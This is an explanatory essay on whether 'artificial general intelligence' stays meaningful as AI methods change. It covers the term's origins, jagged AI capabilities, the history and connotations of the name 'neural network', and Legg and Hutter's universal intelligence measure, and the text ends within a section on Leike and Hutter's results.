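# Whether the concept of artificial general intelligence stays meaningful as AI methods change

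## The term AGI and what it would take for it to keep its meaning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and the term also appears in forecasts, contracts and government policies, but people define it differently. By late 2026, some researchers and executives believed AGI already existed, some thought it was far off, and some thought the term no longer had a definite meaning.

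This disagreement is partly about what AI systems can do and partly about what "AGI" means. The people who introduced the term around 2000 used "general" to distinguish the systems they hoped to build from existing ones, such as chess programs, that could each do only one thing. AI methods have changed several times since. Systems can now write software and prove theorems but have trouble with routine office work, so it is unclear whether the term still refers to a single capability.

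### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper on how new technologies could destabilise relations between armed states. The paper was mainly about molecular manufacturing, and he defined AGI only near the end, in a passage on AI as an additional factor. He meant systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in such tasks.

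The term in its present use comes from a book title. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers with ambitious AI projects, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled that he thought this title too edgy, because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the proposal to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives the date as "2002 or so" and says that someone pointed him to Gubrud's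 article a few years later.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly insulting name for a program as good at chess as IBM's Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the single statistical dimension psychologists use to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. But he had doubts about "general", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

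In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to the finished book, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted the new term with "narrow AI", which they thought described the vast majority of the field. Their examples of narrow AI were programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and act autonomously. They said AI research had originally focused on this goal, but most of the field had given it up because it proved so hard.

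Others who remember the period disagree about how fair the contrast was. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to AI's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative". She says it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time, although work on games and other narrow problems later helped the whole field. In both accounts, much of the term's meaning came from the kinds of work it excluded.

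### Changing methods and the AI effect

In the first decades of AI, researchers wrote the rules by hand. The General Problem Solver, an early program, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, employed people to type in common-sense knowledge as logical formulas. In the 2010s the leading method was to train a neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights to fit examples, on one task such as recognising images or playing Go. Developers train large language models (LLMs) to predict text, but people can use a single LLM for translation, programming, tutoring and many other tasks. Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, followed in 2024. Developers have since turned such models into agents that can browse the web, run code and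 work on a task for hours. They do this with a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions.

Pennachin and Goertzel allowed for this kind of change. They sorted the approaches of their day into eight families and wrote that AGI might still arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here". Neural networks, which later came to dominate, were one of the eight, though Pennachin and Goertzel noted that they had led to fewer direct attempts at AGI than approaches based on hand-written symbols. They themselves hoped to reach AGI by combining several approaches.

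The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Chess is the standard example. On 11 May 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov, who had never lost an official match according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, lost the last game of his match against the computer Deep Blue. Critics answered that the machine had won by brute-force search and understood nothing, and championship chess lost much of its standing as evidence of machine intelligence.

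This can be an honest correction, although some observers regard it as moving the goalposts. People had assumed that playing chess at that level required a good deal of intelligence of other kinds, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. The distinction between narrow and general AI gives a sounder reason to discount Deep Blue than a changed view of chess does, because the program could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. That reason does not apply to an LLM, which may play chess badly and still be able to draft a contract, translate it and write the software to file it.

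### The word, the concept, the operational definition and the goal

Arguments about AGI often run together four things that can change separately.

The term AGI can stay in use while its meaning changes. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), writes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since drifted. Mitchell traces one such change. Early descriptions of AGI included physical work, as in the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. When robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical work, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* adds that the definition later narrowed to tasks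 with economic value, the standard that OpenAI wrote into its charter.

The concept of AGI is the idea that people use the term to express. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, described it as intelligence that is a general-purpose capability and extends to fundamentally new areas. They left the precise definition open as one of the questions for the field to study. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) doubts that better systems will settle the definition. Aguilera Briones likens AGI to the philosopher W. B. Gallie's essentially contested concepts, which are terms, often from politics, art or morality, that competent speakers keep disagreeing about because they mix description with approval. The paper leaves undecided whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but even a partial likeness supports the prediction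 that people could agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether to call it generally intelligent.

An operational definition states which measurement or test settles whether the term applies. Alan Turing offered one in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of move explication, the deliberate replacement of a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that suits some purpose. Making a concept exact requires choices that the loose version leaves unstated. Aguilera Briones finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The same system can pass or fail depending on how someone sets them.

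A laboratory can also pursue AGI as a goal without defining it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. They conclude that the term is a vague signifier that helps companies attract money and avoid accountability. The quotation alone does not support that conclusion, since medical researchers also work towards "a cure for cancer" without agreeing in advance on what would count as one. An undefined goal becomes a problem when somebody claims to have reached it. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era in September 2026, he named no definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), he called AGI more of a mission-level concept.

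Keeping the four apart prevents some bad inferences. When every leading system passes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems), it no longer works as an operational definition, but the concept behind it may be unaffected. Similarly, a company can stop using the word and keep building the same thing.

### Three questions for any definition

Whether AGI keeps its meaning as methods change depends on the answers to three questions:

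1. Do rival definitions come true at about the same time?
2. Does the definition apply whatever method a system uses?
3. Does the definition still separate systems that exist from systems that do not?

Rival definitions do no harm if they pick out the same things. Mercury and alcohol thermometers rely on different liquids, but their readings agree closely enough that nobody has to say which kind of temperature they mean. If all serious definitions of AGI were met within a year or two of each other, people could likewise use the term without specifying a definition. Aguilera Briones tested whether the definitions agree on the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on staged levels of capability, a human-style profile of mental abilities,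 or efficiency in learning new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

One person chose those definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might score differently. A split verdict on one date also doesn't show how many years apart the definitions would be met. It does show that people using different definitions can argue past each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to differing definitions, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives the same explanation for disputes over whether AGI has already arrived.

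The main reason to expect the dates to spread out is that AI ability is jagged, meaning it is superhuman at some tasks and below that of most people at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the phrase "jagged intelligence" has been traced to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The related phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

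The pattern persists in much stronger systems. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on a test of office workflows. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how hard the benchmark's makers set the tasks. Still, few people who do office work for a living could solve any of the mathematics problems.

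A system with jagged abilities would meet different definitions of AGI at different times. Suppose that one definition requires human-level ability on average across a hundred tasks, and another requires it on every task. If ability rose evenly, a system would meet both on the same day. With a jagged profile, very high scores on some tasks bring the average up to human level early, while the weakest task delays meeting the stricter definition, perhaps for years. The system would meet a definition limited to paid computer work on yet another date. Gubrud partly anticipated this in 1997, when he predicted that AI would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

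People's abilities are uneven too, but people can often use a strength to cover a weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a coding agent that failed repeatedly at proposing chess endgame positions. It had chess software loaded and could have written code to check its answers, but did not. Performance can also be uneven within a single task, and a test that reports only an average can miss this. The networks in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* learned an artificial prediction problem with an average error less than one-thirtieth of the researchers' threshold, but they misplaced as much as a quarter of the probability on specially constructed inputs.

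More computing power may not make a model's abilities more even. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that larger models can do worse on certain benchmarks and that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. These findings come from particular tests, and developers may quickly fix weaknesses they know about. How far the definitions of AGI diverge therefore has to be checked case by case.

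The term AGI was meant from early on to be independent of method. Goertzel told MIRI that earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the problem to a particular approach, and that he wanted to separate the goal from the approach. He kept the AGI conferences open to every approach for that reason. Burnell and colleagues likewise describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

A definition of AGI can still contain assumptions about method. Under the definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the 2007 book, an AGI must be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. A standard LLM's weights stay fixed after training, but it can pick up a new procedure within a conversation or from notes that its harness stores. The question of whether this counts as learning hardly arose in 2007. With agents, it is similarly unclear what is being tested.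 Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The line between existing and hypothetical systems has moved the most. In 2001 every working AI system was narrow, so "AGI" could refer to hypothetical systems without anyone having to say exactly where the boundary was. The loosest part of Pennachin and Goertzel's description, solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, now fits any good LLM. A definition can also be too strict. If "general" meant able to solve every kind of problem, nothing would ever qualify, including people. Making the definition stricter each time a system meets it would keep AGI in the future, but only by repeating the AI effect, and the term would then mean little more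 than "better than what we have".

A definition still has meaning once something satisfies it. People kept using the word "aeroplane" after the first successful flights, but it now referred to a class of existing machines rather than to something they hoped to build. The term AGI could change in the same way if people who favour different definitions came to agree on which machines it covers.

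## The name "neural network" and the associations it carries

The term "neural network" is older than "AGI" and has outlasted several changes of method. In the 1940s such terms referred to networks of nerve cells. Engineers now use "neural network" for software that they mostly don't intend as a model of the brain. Specialists can still define it mathematically, but people who don't know the mathematics have to rely on what the words suggest.

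### From nerve cells to trainable units

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) used "neuron" to mean the biological cell, which they simplified with five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active within a short period. The only significant delay occurs at the synapses, the junctions between cells. One active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The wiring of the network never changes.

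Under these assumptions, the firing of a neuron corresponds to a statement that is true or false, so McCulloch and Pitts could describe a network in logic. They could also design a network to fit a given description. One of their examples was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it touches the skin for longer. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor was active one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps.

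McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change with use. They argued that an imaginary network with fixed parts could behave the same way as one that learned, but added that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt thought that refining such logical networks would never explain biological intelligence, partly because they needed unrealistically exact wiring. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he proposed "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" whose connections were largely random. Points on an artificial retina sent impulses to association units. Each unit added up its excitatory impulses, subtracted the inhibitory ones, and fired if the result reached a threshold. Active units gained "value", which made their later impulses more effective and let the perceptron learn to give similar images the same response.

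In Rosenblatt's perceptron, the neuron became a hypothetical cell simple enough to analyse with probability theory. Rosenblatt still had biology in mind, and in some versions the cells competed for metabolic materials. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", not an invention for recognising patterns. He also put "neurons" in quotation marks there when he used the word for the perceptron's units.

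Press coverage was less careful. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July 1958, as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls, and a Tulsa newspaper printed "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the US Navy, which paid for the research, also exaggerated. It announced in its Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) that Rosenblatt had proven the idea of a nonliving system that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control. The machine was still about a year from completion, and the demonstration was a simulation on an IBM computer.

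Researchers soon disagreed about what perceptrons could do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of their limits. For example, a single threshold unit cannot detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone would have to reach the threshold, so both together would reach it too, and the unit would fire when it should not. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened about twenty years later. In the meantime, most AI researchers worked on programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

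The revival of the 1980s was called connectionism, the view that perception and thought arise from many simple units working in parallel, with knowledge stored in the strengths of their connections. Rosenblatt had already called his own position "connectionist" in 1958. Olazaran describes the units of this period as "simplified neurons". Psychologists used them to model the mind, and engineers used them to recognise patterns, whether or not a brain did it the same way.

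The units also changed. Networks with several layers could overcome the limits of a single unit, but they needed a training method. Backpropagation, the method that spread in the 1980s, works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. This requires a small change in a connection to make a small difference to the output. With an all-or-none unit, a small change usually makes no difference and occasionally flips the output. Researchers therefore used units with graded outputs. One can interpret a graded output as a rate of firing, but these units no longer modelled the all-or-none impulse that McCulloch and Pitts had started from.

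The neurobiologist William Calvin objected to the name in *Why "neural nets" is a bad name* (1987), a message to an online discussion group. He pointed out that his field already used "neural network" for real circuits such as the retina. He called the artificial ones "pseudo-neural" and thought they needed their own name. Backpropagation, he wrote, works in pseudo-neural networks but had not yet been seen in real ones. Without "pseudo" and "real", that sentence would contradict itself. Calvin also correctly predicted that the technology would lead to consumer products and that its connection with neuroscience would weaken further.

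### The artificial neuron today

Deep learning, the method behind most AI since the 2010s, trains networks with many layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2, the weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.5 and −0.25, and the bias b is 0.1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, and since this is above zero, the output is also 0.1. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.15 and the output is 0.

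"Learning" means adjusting the weights and the bias. If the output for the original inputs should have been 0.2, a training program could raise the weights by 0.01 and 0.02, in proportion to their inputs, and the bias by 0.01. The unit would then give 0.51 − 0.46 + 0.11 = 0.16, which is closer to the target. Training a large network repeats this kind of correction across billions of weights.

Most of today's LLMs are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. In one kind, the feed-forward layers, "neuron" usually refers to a unit much like the one above, although many recent models use a smoother function than max(0, ·) or multiply two weighted sums together. The model applies the same units separately to every piece of a text, so a single "neuron" has 10,000 outputs in a document of 10,000 pieces, and the word now refers to a position in an array of numbers.

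The other layers use a mechanism called attention. For each piece of text, the model calculates weights that add up to one and uses them to average information from other pieces. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, an essay from April 2026, describes this mechanism as only "loosely inspired" by human attention. No part of the mechanism obviously corresponds to a nerve cell.

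A biological neuron does many things that the artificial unit does not. McCulloch and Pitts listed several of them in 1943, before they set most of them aside:

- A nerve cell sends impulses at particular times. They travel at anything from less than one to more than 150 metres per second, and the cell takes over half a millisecond to respond to the impulses that reach it. The formula contains no time at all.
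- After it fires, the cell briefly cannot fire again, and its sensitivity then returns to normal over a longer period. The artificial unit keeps no trace of its previous calculation.
- Electrical and chemical changes raise and lower the cell's threshold as it is working. In a standard trained model the weights and bias stay fixed during use.
- The cell's branching input fibres can process signals before they reach the cell body, and the cell responds to many different chemical messengers. The formula has one kind of signal and adds everything up at once.
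- The cell grows, gains and loses connections, and uses energy to keep itself alive.

An engineer who wants to translate a text doesn't need any of this, but the omissions matter when someone uses the name "neural network" to draw conclusions about the software from what brains do.

### Explanations in law journals

The legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald looked for such conclusions in his own field by reviewing every use of "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals between 2015 and 2021. He reported the results in The Conversation in 2022. Most of the nearly 50 papers tried to explain the term, but only three tried to engage with the mathematics beyond a broad reference to statistics. Two used a visual aid, and none used a formula or computer code. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and the overwhelming majority of those suggested that AI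 systems actually replicate how human minds or brains work.

A Federal Court judge drew one such comparison in an Australian patent case. The patent application named an AI system as the inventor, and the commissioner for patents rejected it. On appeal, the judge allowed it. He found that "inventor" describes a function that either a person or a thing can perform, as "dishwasher" does in Fitzgerald's illustration. He also reasoned by analogy with human neurons that the system could count as autonomous. The Full Federal Court later overturned the decision.

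Fitzgerald concludes that the metaphor misleads judges and policymakers. His figures show how legal scholars explain neural networks, but not that the name caused them to explain it that way. Lawyers might have compared the software to a brain under any name, since the rest of the vocabulary ("learning", "memory", "intelligence") also suggests the comparison. The judge's first argument did not depend on the brain comparison, so he might have reached the same decision without it. The review does establish that many of these scholars offered their readers little besides the analogy.

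### Borrowed terms and wishful names

Researchers in a new field often need to describe things they have no words for, so they borrow words from an older field. This is common in science and often harmless, but a borrowed term brings related terms with it. Once engineers call a unit a "neuron" and the adjustment of its weights "learning", it seems natural to ask what the network remembers, pays attention to or understands. These may be good questions, but even before anyone has investigated, the vocabulary makes it seem likely that the network does these things.

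In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) write that neuroscientists explain the brain as a kind of computer, while technologists explain the computer to the public as a kind of brain. They argue that people who hear both comparisons credit computers with too much wisdom and human minds with too little complexity. They quote a warning from 1984 that if a computer's "beliefs" are only dispositions to act, someone who uses the same word for people may come to think that human beliefs are nothing more than that.

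Some scientists reply that the comparison is literally true, because brains and laptops both meet an abstract mathematical definition of a computer. Baria and Cross answer that a literally true description can still mislead, just as it would be unwise to advertise a gun as a hole-puncher even though, in a sense, it is one.

Their evidence that this happens with AI is thinner. They describe a protest at Stanford's medical centre, where staff blamed "the algorithm" for giving administrators early access to COVID-19 vaccines. The algorithm was a simple formula that a few people had designed. The word helped hide who was responsible, but it comes from mathematics, and people at Stanford could be misled by it without thinking of a brain.

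The computer scientist Drew McDermott had raised a related problem from inside AI in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which criticised researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called names such as "understand" and "goal" a major source of simple-mindedness in AI programs, in a passage reproduced in *danger of suggestive terminology*. Ordinary programmers also benefit from naming things by their purpose. But anyone can check whether a procedure called SORT puts a list in order, while there is no agreed way to check whether one called UNDERSTAND understands, so people can mistake the name for evidence that it does. McDermott proposed calling the procedure something meaningless, such as G0034, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood.

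"Neural network" describes what the early networks were supposed to resemble rather than what they were supposed to achieve, so it is not quite a wishful name in this sense. "Perceptron" comes closer, since it implies that the machine can perceive. Nanna Inie and Emily Bender revived McDermott's warning for current systems in Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, where they argue for more accurate descriptions in research, journalism and everyday speech, even if these feel awkward at first.

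Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni make a stronger charge in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They write that AI terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" show "strategic polysemy", meaning that each carries a narrow technical sense and a broader human sense at once. A company can then attract attention with the broad sense and retreat to the narrow one under criticism. This poorly describes the origin of "neural network", because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt were studying the brain and said where their models departed from it. The double meaning arose later, as engineers kept using the term for systems that were no longer meant to model biology.

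### Experiments on wording

Two experiments that tested humanlike descriptions of AI found that they affected readers much less than critics of such language often assume. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, claims for example that describing an AI system as an "artificial brain" strongly affects what people expect of it.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closest to testing the term "neural network" itself. They wrote short advertisements for 16 fictitious products, each in a humanlike and a plain version, and asked 954 people to choose between pairs. One group of advertisements used biological metaphors, including "neural networks", which became "weighted networks" in the plain version. When participants chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the biological wording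 slightly less than half the time (301 of 633 choices in the first study and 300 of 610 in the second). Neither the biological metaphors nor humanlike language as a whole produced a significant overall preference.

However, trust differs from belief, since a participant might have concluded that a product worked like a brain and trusted it less for that reason. The advertisements also changed other words along with "neural".

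Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured beliefs more directly. They edited articles about LLMs and recommendation systems into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on whether the wording affected beliefs about AI matching human teachers.

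To check that its method could detect a change, the study had another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, this group had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. A text's claims mattered more than whether it used humanlike words. But all 815 people in the final sample lived in the United States, and they read the texts in a single session, so the study cannot rule out a gradual effect over years.

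No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the effect of the term "neural network" on its own. A direct test would give two groups the same explanation of the software, call it a neural network for one group and a weighted network for the other, and ask both what else the software can probably do. Even that might underestimate the effect, since most participants would already have heard "neural network" many times. The claim that the term misleads people therefore rests on examples such as Fitzgerald's, and the most similar experiments give some reason to doubt that changing the name alone would have much effect.

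### Arguments for keeping the name

One defence of the name is that the analogy with the brain has been productive. Fitzgerald notes that the 1943 model became useful for designing logic circuits, even though he considers it a failure as an account of neurons. Rosenblatt based much of his approach on theories of how the brain stores memories, especially those of Donald Hebb and Friedrich Hayek. Rosenblatt's central idea, that a system can store what it learns in its connections, still applies to every LLM.

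It is harder to say how much ideas from the brain contributed to later progress. The essay *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* accepts that the links with neuroscience are real and fruitful. But getting any model to work takes long hours of debugging and tuning, so when a brain-inspired design succeeds, it is difficult to tell whether the inspiration or the tuning was responsible. Researchers also rarely publish the brain-inspired ideas that failed. Although a productive analogy justifies studying brains further, it gives little reason to keep the name "neural network", because engineers could have borrowed the same ideas and called the result a weighted network.

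The other defence is that the name does not mislead specialists. James Watt measured steam engines against horses, and mechanics use the word "horsepower" without misunderstanding how engines work. People who train neural networks likewise know that a unit is a weighted sum. McDermott conceded at the end of his attack that most AI workers were "aware of the pitfalls of a difficult field".

This is probably right about the word "neuron", but less reassuring about the vocabulary as a whole. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites evidence that experts as well as novices show many of the effects of seeing technology as humanlike, although that evidence comes from a 1999 study, which predates LLMs. And the people who decide on patents, regulation and purchases are often not specialists.

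The comparison with horsepower also depends on the term having a precise definition, which not every borrowed term has. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds of work per second, so a buyer can measure an engine's power without knowing anything about horses. "Neural network" is similarly well defined, since anyone in doubt can check the formula.

### What "general" and "intelligence" bring to AGI

The term AGI takes both "general" and "intelligence" from the study of people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. If a colleague can prove difficult theorems, it is reasonable to assume that she can also keep a calendar. The word "intelligence" leads people to assume the same about a machine, which may be a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's scores, very high in advanced mathematics and much lower in office work, are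 hard to reconcile with this assumption. Some people will trust such a system with tasks it does poorly, and others will decide that it was never intelligent.

"General" can mean that a system handles many kinds of task, which is how Pennachin and Goertzel used it when they contrasted AGI with narrow AI. It can also suggest a single underlying ability that explains success at all of them. Goertzel liked that the term echoed psychologists' g factor, so this second meaning was present from the beginning. A developer could in principle achieve breadth without a single underlying ability, by training a system separately on each of a thousand tasks, so breadth alone is not evidence of such an ability.

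The public may not distinguish AGI from AI. Baria and Cross quote the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, who said on a podcast that when lay people hear "artificial intelligence" they imagine what computer scientists would call artificial general intelligence. Her remark was not a survey result, but if it is correct, many listeners never drew the distinction that "AGI" was meant to express, and they may understand an announcement of AGI as news of something they thought already existed.

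AGI is also a wishful name in McDermott's sense, since it refers to what researchers hope to build, so one can try his remedy of renaming it. A neural network renamed G0034 is still specified by its formula, but what remains of AGI after renaming depends on whose definition one had in mind, and very few of those definitions include a formula.

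## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and the dispute over whether any intelligence is general

One of the few definitions with a formula comes from two computer scientists, Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wanted a single measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically, without mentioning any method of building AI.

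### The formula

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), and the agent chooses an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best strategy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because a rat or a simple program cannot understand instructions.

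The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of them.
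- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, which is called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ is the final score.

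A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a trillion random digits require a program about as long as the string itself.

The weights must differ because infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58.

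The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. The measure depends only on how well an agent performs, so it can still apply however AI methods change. Legg and Hutter would even accept an impossibly large table of prepared answers as intelligent, as long as it performed well.

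The definition is much harder to apply. No program can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The formula also has no threshold above which an agent counts as an AGI. Nobody knows what a human would score, which would be the obvious threshold. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human's score might be unimpressive compared with those of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

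### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, one word sets up a game that would take pages of code in another language. The weights in the formula therefore depend on which reference machine is chosen.

Suppose that there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest program for the card game is 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game. Agent B expects the opposite. Their scores are:

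A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.4625

B: 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1625

On another reference machine, the card game might have the 1-bit program and the maze the 3-bit one. The weights would swap, so A would score 0.1625 and B would score 0.4625. B would then count as more intelligent than A, even though neither agent had changed.

The invariance theorem partly protects Kolmogorov complexity from this problem. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. A 100-bit translator hardly affects the complexity of a billion-bit file, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The simplest environments contribute most to the score, and their programs are so short that the translator's length matters a great deal.

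Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

An agent that does better than another in every environment scores higher under any weighting. The choice of weights matters when each agent does better in some environments, as is normal when abilities are jagged. This is the case when comparing people with current AI systems.

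### Leike and Hutter's negative results

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter investigated how much the choice of reference machine could matter. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI initially assigns each computable environment a probability in proportion to its weight. It updates these probabilities as it observes more and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible universal intelligence score if its probabilities and the score use the same reference machine.

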